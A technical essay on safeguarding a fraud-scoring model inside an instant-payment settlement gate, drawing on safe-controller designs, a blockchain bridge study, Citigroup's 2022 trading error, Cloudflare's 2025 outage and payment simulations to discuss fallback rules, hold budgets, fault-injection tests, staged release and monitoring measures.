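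According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the safe controller only has to maintain or restore safety by verified means. It can perform worse than the controller it replaces. A delivery robot, for example, might use a neural network to cross a crowded square quickly and a few lines of ordinary code to brake when it gets too close to someone.

The monitor must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can return the machine to a stable condition. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) explains that the certified size of this region limits how much freedom the complex controller can have. The paper's method calculates the region at runtime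 and can switch between several safe controllers. In tests on path tracking for mobile robots, the system stayed safe despite injected faults.

Rules-only operation resembles switching to a safe controller, and the analogy works well for mistaken holds. The gate can count the holds as they accumulate, staff can see that something is wrong, and most of the held payments can still reach their payees on time. Switching off the model's influence returns the system to a known state.

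It fails for mistaken releases. A robot drifting towards a wall can brake, but no controller can reverse a final transfer. The bank also cannot measure how close it is to a fraud, because confirmation may arrive weeks later. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) similarly distinguishes safety monitors, which usually guard a continuous process, from a gate that checks a single change to a computer system before it happens. A settlement gate is of the second kind and must finish its check before the money moves.

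The fixed rules are also a weaker fallback than a robot's brake. A robot is usually safe once it stops, but a payment system has no equivalent action, because releasing every payment lets fraud through and holding every payment makes rent and wages late. Even running on the rules alone misses the frauds that only the model would have flagged.

A second copy of the same software cannot replace a simpler fallback. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that redundant copies remain vulnerable to shared design faults, so it favours components that work in different ways. A backup classifier from the same vendor may well return the same wrong score as the main one.

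### A blockchain bridge with three modes

A system can also have a mode between normal operation and a complete stop. *ASAS-BridgeAMM* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents one for a cross-chain bridge, a service that lets people move assets between blockchains. Thieves have emptied several bridges within minutes or hours because, once a bridge accepted a forged or stolen approval, nothing else limited the loss.

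The design combines a bridge with an automated market maker, a program that exchanges one asset for another from a shared pool at a price set by a formula. It has three modes:

| Mode | Main trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Messages between the blockchains arrive promptly and the collateral is sufficient | Standard fees and limits |
| Restricted | Messages are late, or collateral falls below 1.15 times the bridge's debts | Larger deductions and tighter withdrawal limits |
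| Halted | Messages are very late, collateral falls below 1.05 times the debts, or a price moves by more than 50% | No withdrawals |

The bridge treats delay as a sign of danger, since an attacker may be holding messages back. As the delay grows, it counts less of what a customer pays in. This deduction, called a haircut, rises from 0.3% to 5%. If a customer exchanges an amount Δx and the pool holds x of that asset and y of the other, she receives

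Δy = y·Δx·(1 − h) / (x + Δx·(1 − h))

where h is the haircut. In the pool used for the tests, which held 10 bitcoin and 420,000 dollar tokens, one bitcoin would buy about 38,200 tokens without a haircut and about 36,400 with a haircut of 5%.

ASAS-BridgeAMM triggers every change of mode with fixed thresholds on delay, price and collateral, and has no learned classifier. It therefore provides evidence about graduated limits, but not about how well fixed rules contain a faulty model.

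You and colleagues replayed 547 days of market prices with 54,700 simulated exchanges. The bridge entered the restricted mode 141 times and the halted mode 4 times. Its largest bad debt in one settlement period was 0.19% of collateral. In 100,000 further simulations with random price falls of up to 50% and random delays, it stayed solvent every time. They also tested ten scenarios, most of them attacks. Automatic halts stopped seven, a separate price check stopped one, and the exchanges in the other two went through without making the bridge insolvent.

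The headline claim of a 73% reduction in worst-case losses does not match the published figures. The comparison bridge has a maximum bad debt of "5%+", and a fall from 5% to 0.19% is a 96% reduction. A 73% reduction would require the comparison bridge to lose about 0.7%. The paper also reports that the protected bridge handled 4.5% more volume than the ordinary one in periods of stress, because depositors left their money in it. A replay of old prices cannot show how depositors would have reacted to a bridge that did not exist, so this result depends on the behaviour the simulation assumed.

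The time thresholds are also inconsistent. The bridge halts after a delay of 60 minutes in the worked example and the attack tests, but after 24 hours in the protocol's specification. A proof in the appendix gives 120 minutes, although it defines the limit as twice a maximum of 30 minutes. The haircut varies too. A 15-minute delay leads to a haircut of 2.65% in the example but 0.3% with the values suggested in the specification. An engineer could not build the tested system from the paper without asking which numbers are right.

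Its intermediate mode is still a useful pattern for a settlement gate. When scores are missing or account data are out of date, the gate can enter a restricted mode that applies the stricter limit on large transfers to new payees. A halt should require stronger grounds, such as a mismatch between the ledger and the gate's record of what it has sent.

An attacker may also trigger a mode deliberately. The relayer, which carries messages between the two blockchains, could stop all withdrawals from the bridge by withholding those messages. The proof that honest transfers will complete assumes that the relayer delivers them on time. Similarly, someone who controls the model server can put the gate into its restricted mode by sending no scores, which is a reason to keep that mode tolerable for honest customers. The bridge returns to normal automatically when conditions improve. A payment gate could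 wait to leave restricted mode until the model has answered reliably for ten minutes, so that it doesn't switch back and forth every few seconds.

### The case for controls before settlement

The strongest version of the argument for acting before settlement is a theorem by two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, divide the controls on an AI agent into review, reversal and prevention. Prevention means making an action impossible, for instance by withholding a permission. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. Without prevention, however much review and reversal the institution adds,

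expected shortfall ≥ θ · min(1, p / (1 − τ))

where θ is the smallest irreversible loss they consider, p is its probability in the worst scenario, and τ is the level, here 0.99. In their example, θ is $50,000 and p is about 0.59%, so the expected shortfall is at least $29,700. The firm in the example tolerates only $2,500. No amount of review or reversal can close that gap, so some prevention is necessary.

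Nagaraj and Lee openly assume that review and reversal have no effect on irreversible losses. Their theorem shows how large the remaining loss must be under that assumption, but it does not prove that later controls are useless, because the assumption already contains that claim. Their numbers are illustrative.

How far the assumption holds for payments depends on when the review happens. An analyst who examines a held payment can stop it completely. The hold is a form of the separate authorisation path described earlier, which Nagaraj and Lee count as prevention. The important boundary in a payment system is the point when a payment becomes final, and both people and software can act before then.

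The assumption is close to the truth after finality, but too strong. At the 9% recovery rate of Brazil's return mechanism, the institution in the running example would recover €3,600 of the €40,000 it loses each day. Detecting a fraud late can also prevent the next one, because staff can add the mule account to the blocked list.

The same calculation can show how much loss a limit on transfer size prevents. Suppose that on 0.2% of days a thief takes over a company's account and sends out €500,000 in one transfer. The average loss over the worst 1% of days is then €100,000. If a person reviews every transfer above €50,000 and recognises the fraud, the thief can send at most €50,000 at a time, and this average falls to €10,000. But ten such transfers in a day would bring the loss back to €500,000, so the account also needs a daily limit.

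### Citigroup's hard blocks and dismissible warnings

Fixed rules can fail without any machine learning in the system. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for value, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

The broker's order system had hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and soft blocks, which produced warnings that a trader could dismiss. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, traces what happened to the orders:

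| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Free to trade until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The broker sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes, 24 times the intended amount, and lost $48 million. The hard blocks immediately stopped more than half of the order's value. The trading program was designed to spread the sales over the day, which left time for other controls to suspend orders and for the trader to notice the mistake. A gate that sends instant payments would not leave that time.

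The hard blocks applied to each company's shares separately. They stopped any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, but the 291 orders that passed averaged about $670 million. No hard block covered the basket as a whole. The firm's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, and the FCA concluded that the same rule in London would have cancelled the whole basket. A company's payroll file can fail in the same way. If an error multiplies 1,000 salaries of €2,000 by ten, each payment is still below a €50,000 limit, but the file now totals €20 million. The gate therefore needs a limit on the whole file as well as on each payment.

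The warnings were much less effective than the hard blocks. The trader received 711 messages in one window that showed only 18 at a time. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large UK banks, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings with one click, without scrolling through the list. A final window showed the remaining value of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". A rule that someone can dismiss this way cannot serve as a deterministic override.

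Missing data made the mistake harder to see. The system could not obtain the index price, so it used −1 and showed the basket's value as −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and did not check the other fields, which gave the correct value. The warning about the basket's total value appeared near the bottom of the long list, but it indicated only that the system could not find the value. A settlement gate should never replace a missing number with one that could be mistaken for real data, and a limit check that lacks a value it needs should hold the payment.

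People who were supposed to monitor the orders did not stop them either. The team that usually monitored them was on leave, and its replacement did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team sent its first email about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the trade. The PRA also criticised the firm for testing its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them.

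One automatic control suspended trading in a share whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, staff raised its threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the error two years later. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have stopped more. When staff loosen a settlement rule in an emergency, the change should expire on a set date unless someone renews it.

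## Test the controls and measure their cost

Separate tests of the model and the gate can both succeed while the two fail together. For example, if the model returned scores in thousandths and the gate read them as millionths, a score of 0.03 would arrive as 0.00003 and the gate would hold nothing. The institution in the running example could test the whole path from score to payment in this order:

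1. Inspect the permissions of every component.
2. Check the gate's verdict for every combination of conditions.
3. Replay past payments with random model outputs.
4. Inject faults into a copy of the system.
5. Run the new system in parallel with the old one, without letting it affect payments.
6. Release it in stages, starting with a small share of customers.

The first three steps do not need a trained model, so engineers can finish them before they have one.

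### Inspect the permissions

*Execution Is the New Attack Surface* compares the actions an operator intends to allow with those a system can carry out through its tools, credentials and connections. It defines the "delegation gap" as the expected loss from actions that are possible but not intended. The classifier should only be able to return a score.

The best way to find out what else the classifier can do is for a tester to log in to its server with its own credentials and try to reach the ledger, the customer database, the gate's settings and the internet. Every attempt should fail. The tester also lists every program and person with a credential for the ledger, and only the gate should be on that list. Backup and monitoring tools need the same inspection because they often have broad access. The institution should repeat these checks after each software change, since a new tool may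 bring its own credentials.

### Check every combination of verdicts

The verdict of the gate's short program depends on the score and six yes-or-no conditions: whether the law forbids the payment, whether it fails a balance or limit check, whether a person must look at it, whether it is on the time-critical list, whether the stricter fallback limit would catch it, and whether the hold budget has room. The score can be missing, below the threshold, or at or above it, so there are 2⁶ × 3 = 192 combinations, which a computer can check in well under a second.

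| Situation | Combinations | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The law forbids the payment | 96 | Refuse |
| Otherwise, it fails a balance or limit check | 48 | Refuse |
| Otherwise, a person must look at it or a check is unfinished | 24 | Hold |
| Otherwise, it is on the time-critical list | 12 | Release |
| Otherwise, the score is missing | 4 | Hold if the stricter limit catches it, release if not |
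| Otherwise, the score is at or above the threshold | 4 | Hold if the budget has room, release if not |
| Otherwise | 4 | Release |

Someone other than the gate's programmer should write down the correct verdicts. If the programmer put the time-critical line first by mistake, the gate would give the wrong verdict in 84 combinations, and in 72 of those it would release a payment it should refuse.

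This check covers the rule completely, so it needs no statistics and doesn't depend on which payments customers send. But it doesn't test whether the answers to the six conditions are correct, so it cannot reveal an outdated sanctions list. It also cannot reveal a fault that arises only across two payments, such as a hold on one payment that frees part of a daily limit for the next.

Engineers can also list short sequences of events and check all of them. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026), a benchmark for software agents that handle a merchant's payment problems, tested its own reference policy this way. It compared the policy with 1,215 alternative plans on each of 40 tasks. Each plan consisted of a wait, an optional retry, another wait and a final action. On eight tasks, at least one plan beat the reference policy, and six of those cases exposed real errors in it. An institution's list of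 correct verdicts may also contain errors, so staff should examine every mismatch before assuming that the gate is wrong.

### Replay past payments with random scores

A replay test runs real past payments through the gate, with a random number generator in place of the model. The test uses random scores because the gate's guarantee should hold for any model output, including combinations that a trained model would rarely produce. The generator should also return missing and invalid answers. A separately written program applies the fixed rules to the same records. The test counts a violation whenever the gate's verdict is more lenient than the rules', the gate refuses a payment that the rules did not refuse, or the number of model holds exceeds the budget.

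The hold budget can run out early and spoil this test. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.01, the gate holds 99% of the payments that could be held and uses up its 500 holds after just over 500 payments. The rest of the replay tests only a gate with no holds left. Testers can avoid this by running one replay that resets the budget every 1,000 payments and another without resetting it.

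Suppose the replay covers 100,000 payments and finds no violation. If each payment had an independent chance p of causing one, the chance of seeing none in n payments would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit for p at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a replay of 100,000 payments shows no violations, the upper limit on the true violation rate is about 3 in 100,000. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the exact form of this limit and stresses that an observed rate of zero is an estimate and doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. The institution settles 100,000 payments a day, so even if a replay of one day shows no violations, there could still be an average of three a day. To show at the same confidence that violations happen less than once a year on average, the institution would have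 to replay about 110 million payments, or three years of traffic, without finding a violation.

The limit is higher when testers want it to hold for several kinds of violation at once. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, give a simple version for M kinds and an error chance of α:

ln(M/α) / n

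With ten kinds, 100,000 payments and 95% confidence, the formula gives a limit of 5.3 in 100,000 for each kind. It needs a fixed list of kinds. Colombi and colleagues prove that if the list is open-ended, no useful limit can depend on the sample size alone.

Testers also have to choose the number of payments in advance. A gate that violates the rules an average of 3 times per 100,000 payments has a 5% chance of completing a replay of that size without a violation. If a tester repeats the replay with new random scores until one has no violations, that gate has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

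Above all, the limit applies only to traffic like that in the replay. If one payment in ten million is both on the time-critical list and forbidden by law, a replay of 100,000 payments has only a 1% chance of including one. The check of all 192 combinations would immediately find a mistake in how such payments are handled. A criminal who learned of the mistake could send them deliberately, so their frequency in past traffic would be a poor guide to their future frequency.

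Random scores do not test the features, so the institution also needs tests such as Abolfadl's, which alter later payments and check that no earlier feature value changes. A replay also cannot show how people would respond to the controls. In a replay by You and colleagues of the period of the 2024 Orbit Chain theft, their bridge triggered its circuit breaker eight times, but the recorded prices could not react.

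### A trading replay with and without caps

*Execution Is the New Attack Surface*, a preprint mainly from the trading company True Trading, measures the effect of caps on a program that sends financial orders. The researchers replayed prices for bitcoin and ether futures on the Binance exchange from 1 September to 1 December 2025. An automated strategy proposed trades, and the researchers added forbidden attempts, such as borrowing too much or using an unauthorised market. A layer between the strategy and the simulated exchange could allow a trade, shrink it or block it.

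| Controls | Largest fall in account value from a peak | Forbidden attempts that got through | Permitted trades blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed limits on borrowing, position size and order rate, with a stop on losses | 11.8% | 88.5% | 1.1% |
| Limits that tighten in risky conditions | 3.3% | 76.0% | 0% |
| Tightening limits and a pause between trades | 3.6% | 75.9% | 0% |
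| All controls, including tighter limits for less trusted sources | 3.2% | 72.8% | 0% |

The fixed limits alone achieved about 80% of the reduction in the largest fall. That supports putting simple limits outside the model, at the point where instructions leave the system. The limits worked mainly by making bad trades smaller, since almost three quarters of forbidden attempts still got through with every control in place.

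Some of the improvement may have come from trading less. The strategy lost money on average both with no controls and with all of them, so smaller trades would have reduced its losses anyway. The zeros in the last column don't count permitted trades that the layer shrank.

A settlement gate cannot shrink a payment in the same way, because sending €100 of the tenant's €500 rent would leave her in arrears. The percentages therefore do not predict how well a hold budget would work. The study also used one three-month period and attacks the researchers designed themselves, so even another trading firm should expect different figures.

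### Inject faults

The next table gives the expected results of running each fault for an hour in a copy of the running example's system. Payments arrive at a steady rate of about 4,200 an hour, the day's 500 holds are unused at the start, and the gate applies the stricter limit when a score is missing. As before, analysts recognise every fraud they review.

| Fault | Payments held | Money at risk | Alarm |
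|---|---|---|---|
| None, for comparison | about 10 | about €1,700 of fraud released | None |
| Highest score for every payment | 500, all within about seven minutes | about €250,000 delayed, and at most €1 million; up to €4,200 of fraud released | Holds reach 300, after about four minutes |
| Lowest score for every payment | None | about €4,200 of fraud released | No flags for an hour |
| Timeout on every request | about 43 | about €800 of fraud released | More than 1% of scores missing over five minutes |
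| Invalid number in every response | about 43 | about €800 of fraud released | First invalid response |
| Account data stop arriving | about 40 | about €900 of fraud released | Data more than five minutes old |
| Wrong rule setting: staff review starts at €500,000 instead of €50,000 | about 10, but none of the transfers between the two amounts | Up to €500,000 for each fraudulent transfer | A test payment of €60,000 gets the wrong verdict when the gate loads the settings |

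If a fault gives every payment the highest score, the hold count jumps and customers complain, but a fault that gives every payment the lowest score is harder to notice because payments seem to be going through normally. The working model flags about ten payments an hour, so an alarm could sound after an hour without flags, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 hours. The alarm needs a longer period at night, when there are fewer payments. To detect the fault sooner, the gate could send the model an invented payment every five minutes and check that it gets a high score. This would reveal a broken model, but an attacker on the server might recognise the invented payment and return the expected score.

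A tester should send an invalid number for a single payment as well as for all of them, because a criminal might find inputs that break the model only for his own transfer. To test the handling of stale data, the tester should also stop just one source, such as the records of card payments. The sample interface measures the time since account data last arrived from any source, so it would still show fresh data and raise no alarm. A separate clock for each source would fix this.

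The wrong rule setting is the most expensive fault in the table, even though the model works perfectly. The gate should therefore run a set of test payments whose correct verdicts are known before it accepts new settings, and keep the old settings if any verdict is wrong.

Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic for many websites, described a failure that combined several of these faults. Its classifier scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions put duplicate rows into the file that lists the model's features. The model normally used about 60 features, but the faulty file exceeded the software's limit of 200.

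Cloudflare's newer software crashed and returned errors to visitors. The older software gave all traffic a score of zero, so websites with rules to block bots turned away many real people. Websites whose rules did not use the score were unaffected. In the running example, a default score of zero would have the opposite effect, because the gate would treat every payment as safe.

An automated test detected Cloudflare's problem about three minutes after it began, but engineers needed almost three hours to stop the faulty files. The system produced a new file every five minutes, sometimes good and sometimes bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff at first suspected an attack. A fault test should therefore include an intermittent fault, and measure both how long the alarm takes to go off and how long staff take to find the cause.

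Testers also need to confirm that each fault occurred. In an earlier version of Sharma's benchmark, one listed type of fault never occurred in 1,605 runs. An error in another version gave all 321 tasks the same pattern of faults. Combinations of faults need their own tests because their effects do not simply add up. For one policy in the benchmark, lost messages cost $77 per task and delayed messages $26, but both together cost $90.

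### Waiting for confirmation in FinalityBench

Each of FinalityBench's 321 simulated tasks concerns one order whose card payment is still pending. The merchant's payment processor, ledger, order system and bank feed may disagree because messages between them arrive late, twice or not at all. A policy has eight minutes to ship the goods, or it can wait, retry the payment, refund it, write it off or pass the case to a person. If it ships and the payment then fails, the merchant loses the goods. If it retries under a new number and the original payment succeeds, the customer pays twice.

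Sharma ran nine programmed policies on every task under five different fault patterns, for 14,445 runs in total. One of the nine, the reference policy, is given the pending payment's outcome in advance. The table compares five of the other policies with the reference.

| Policy | Exactly right on average | Exactly right under all five patterns | Average loss compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
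| Read the processor once and act | 14.0% | 14.0% | $299 |
| Follow the majority of the four systems | 33.5% | 16.2% | $229 |
| Ship as soon as the ledger shows an entry | 65.7% | 32.7% | $164 |
| Keep checking and deciding in a loop | 54.0% | 17.4% | $128 |
| Wait for authoritative confirmation | 85.4% | 85.4% | $31 |

The waiting policy queries a source that reads the true record of the payment. This source returns "unknown" until the payment has succeeded or failed, and until then the policy does nothing irreversible. The policy was never exactly right when the outcome came after the shipping deadline, and it lost an average of $245 on those tasks.

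The waiting policy's score is the same under all five patterns because the simulated faults never affect the source it reads. Sharma acknowledges that this results from the design, and that he has not tested a slow or unavailable source. The costs are also assumed, although the waiting policy beat every policy that did not wait for confirmation under all 45 sets of costs he tried.

Forty-five pairs of tasks look identical when the policy has to decide, but the payment later succeeds in one task of each pair and fails in the other. Because most payments succeed, shipping on the first ledger entry has the second-highest average accuracy among the eight policies without advance knowledge. But it loses the most money on these pairs, $254 per task compared with $104 for the waiting policy.

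These results apply most directly to what the gate does after it sends a transfer, and they support checking with the payment system before any retry. They provide little evidence about holding suspicious payments. No authoritative source can confirm before settlement that a payment is legitimate, so waiting two hours helps only if someone uses the time to investigate.

A useful test for a fraud classifier is to pair an honest payment with a fraudulent one that has the same ten feature values. The classifier must give both the same score, so testers can add up the cost of holding both or releasing both. Average accuracy doesn't show that cost because most payments are honest.

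### Limited analysts in PixSim

Zeimarani and colleagues used their simulator of Brazil's Pix system to test what happens when a model flags more payments than analysts can review. The simulation had 1.08 million accounts and a fraud rate taken from accepted claims. It compared four policies, first with six analysts and then with three:

| Policy | Stopped before settlement, six analysts | Lost, six analysts | Stopped before settlement, three analysts | Lost, three analysts |
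|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 79% | 0% | 79% |
| Send high scores to analysts, up to an hourly cap | 32% | 41% | 22% | 53% |
| Fixed thresholds for review and automatic refusal | 57% | 12% | 24% | 32% |
| Review threshold that rises as the queue grows | 52% | 22% | 40% | 31% |

The percentages are shares of the money that criminals tried to take from victims. The remaining money was recovered later or stopped at a mule account, partly because the simulation applied the same policy at every institution. A single institution should therefore focus more on the money stopped before settlement.

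With six analysts, automatic refusals stopped the most fraud because they took no review time. With three analysts, 77% of alerts under the fixed thresholds expired before anyone reviewed them, and those payments settled by default. Only 12% expired when the threshold rose as the queue grew. Schedules mattered as much as staff numbers. Six analysts let 52% of alerts expire under the fixed thresholds when their hours were spread evenly over the day, but only 2% when their shifts followed the flow of payments.

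The institution in the running example does not let a score refuse payments, so it cannot copy the second-to-last policy in the table. It could schedule more analysts when there are more payments and raise its threshold as the queue grows, while keeping the hold budget as a ceiling.

The simulator also shows why automatic refusals need a cap. Zeimarani and colleagues added random noise to the scores until the model's AUROC fell to about 0.70 on fraudulent transfers it had not seen in training. Many scores reached the maximum, and the policy with automatic refusals refused 422,800 honest payments in 20 days, compared with about 400 when the model worked well. The policy with an hourly cap on alerts refused 8,894, almost 50 times fewer. This is the closest published test of a model that gives every payment the highest score.

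Even the capped policy did more harm than good with such a poor model. Its fraud losses and the estimated harm to honest customers together came to 85% of the money at stake, compared with 78% without any intervention. That is a reason to switch to rules-only operation once staff know the model has failed. The threshold that rose with the queue had a maximum of 0.999, and at a more moderate noise level, so many scores exceeded this maximum that 99% of its alerts expired.

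In a simulated fraud wave with five times as much fraud and the same six analysts, each policy stopped only 9 to 16% of the fraudulent money before settlement. Raising the hold budget during a real wave would therefore achieve little without more analysts.

These results depend on assumptions about the analysts, for which the researchers found no public data. They assume that a review takes a median of six minutes, and that analysts recognise 85% of payments from stolen accounts but only 55% of scams in which the victim makes the payment. They also assume that analysts wrongly refuse 3% of the honest payments they review. If all 30 frauds flagged each day in the running example were such scams, analysts would release 13 or 14 of them, worth about €27,000. They would also refuse about six honest payments a day. The institution has to measure its own analysts' accuracy before relying on the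 lower loss figures used so far.

### Run in parallel, then release in stages

In a parallel run, the new system receives live payments and records its verdicts, but the old system still decides what happens to each payment. Staff can see how many payments the new system would hold, how much of each budget it would use and how quickly it responds under real traffic. A parallel run also provides better evidence about fraud than normal operation. As Zeimarani and colleagues point out, nobody observes whether a blocked payment would have been fraudulent. But during a parallel run, the old system releases some payments that the new one flagged, and later fraud reports can show which of those flags were right.

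Those reports take weeks to arrive, and the number of frauds determines how long the run must last. To measure a detection rate of about 60% to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, the institution needs about 370 frauds. Collecting them would take just over a week at 50 frauds a day, but about two years at the more realistic rate of one every two days. An institution with that little fraud can still use a short parallel run to check the number of holds, but the run will give only a rough estimate of the detection rate.

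Staff should write down the pass conditions before the run starts. Zeimarani and colleagues' simulations show why. In their first ten simulations with four analysts, the queue-aware policy lost less money than the fixed thresholds. They then set a criterion for confirming the result and ran ten new simulations, which did not meet it.

The institution can then let the model's holds take effect for 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone. It should choose customers at random and keep each one in the same group, so that limits per customer still work. The hold budget should grow in proportion, from 5 a day to 50 and then 500. At 1%, the model flags about two payments a day, which is too few to show a moderate rise in false positives, but this stage can reveal a hold that never ends or a message that confuses customers. At 10%, the model flags about 23 payments a day, and if the false-positive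 rate doubled, it would flag about 43, an increase that chance alone would almost never produce.

New model versions and data files also need to be tested on a small group before full release. Cloudflare sent each feature file to its whole network within minutes because bots change their methods quickly, and the faulty file spread just as fast. Fraudsters change their methods too, but an update to a fraud model can usually wait a few hours for staff to test it. A new entry on the list of known mule accounts is more urgent and does not change the model, so it can take effect immediately after a format check.

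At every stage, staff should practise switching to rules-only operation and record how long it takes. Cloudflare's plans after the failure included more switches for turning features off across its whole network and stricter checks on the configuration files it generates itself.

### Measures to keep in operation

After full release, these measures help staff find out which part has failed:

| Measure | Normal value in the running example | Warning sign | Likely fault |
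|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful holds | about 200 a day | More of them, with no more fraud found | Faulty model update, or a change in honest customers' habits |
| Time to release | Within two hours, with few holds expiring | Longer waits for the same number of holds | Too few analysts, or shifts at the wrong hours |
| Fraud missed | about €40,000 a day | A rise over several weeks | A new type of fraud, or criminals who can obtain low scores |
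| Share of the hold budget used | 46% | Close to zero | The model flags nothing |
| Share of the hold budget used | 46% | 100% early in the day | Faulty update, fraud wave or deliberate decoys |
| Payments the rules stop despite a low score | Set from past data | A sudden fall | A rule has stopped working, or someone has loosened it |
| High scores that the time-critical list cancels | Set from past data | A sudden rise | A wrong entry on the list, or criminals using a listed account |
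| Planted frauds that reviewers release | Set from the first months | A rise | Reviewers approve by habit |

Staff should break down wrongful holds by customer group, because a stable total can hide a sharp rise for one group. They should also track the release time for the slowest 5% of holds as well as the average. If 95% of holds end within half an hour and the rest last two hours, the average is at most about 35 minutes, but more than ten customers a day wait long enough to miss a deadline.

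Missed fraud should count towards the day of the payment, not the day of the report. Otherwise a burst of reports about last month's frauds looks like a problem with today's model. Recording how each fraud got through also helps, because only those the model gave a low score call for a better model. Others may have got through because the hold expired, an analyst released the payment, or the budget was empty.

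The two kinds of override need separate counts. If a faulty setting disables a rule on the same day that the time-critical list starts cancelling more holds, the total may not change. At Citigroup's London broker, nobody reviewed the loosened threshold for two years. A weekly count of the orders it stopped might have prompted someone to ask why the number had fallen.

Habitual approval is hard to detect from ordinary results. About 87% of the flagged payments are honest, so an analyst who releases every payment without looking is right that often. A day without refusals is also weak evidence of habitual approval, because an analyst who reviews 38 payments carefully but recognises only 55% of the frauds has about a 6% chance of refusing no fraud that day. Supervisors can learn more by planting copies of past frauds in the queue, disconnected from the ledger, and by comparing the time spent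 on each review with the usual ten minutes. They could also have a second analyst review ten released payments a day without seeing the first analyst's decision.

The institution can use the same records to check whether the controls are worth their cost. At an assumed €50 an hour, reviewing 230 payments a day costs about €1,900. This stops up to €60,000 of fraud a day, or about €33,000 if analysts recognise only 55% of it. If fraud made up a more realistic 0.002% of the value settled, or one €2,000 fraud every two days, the model would still flag about 200 honest payments a day, which would cost about €1,700 to review. It would catch one fraud every three or four days, saving at most €600 a day on average. The institution would then lose money in normal operation, even before counting the harm to customers whose payments it delayed. It would need a higher threshold or a better model.
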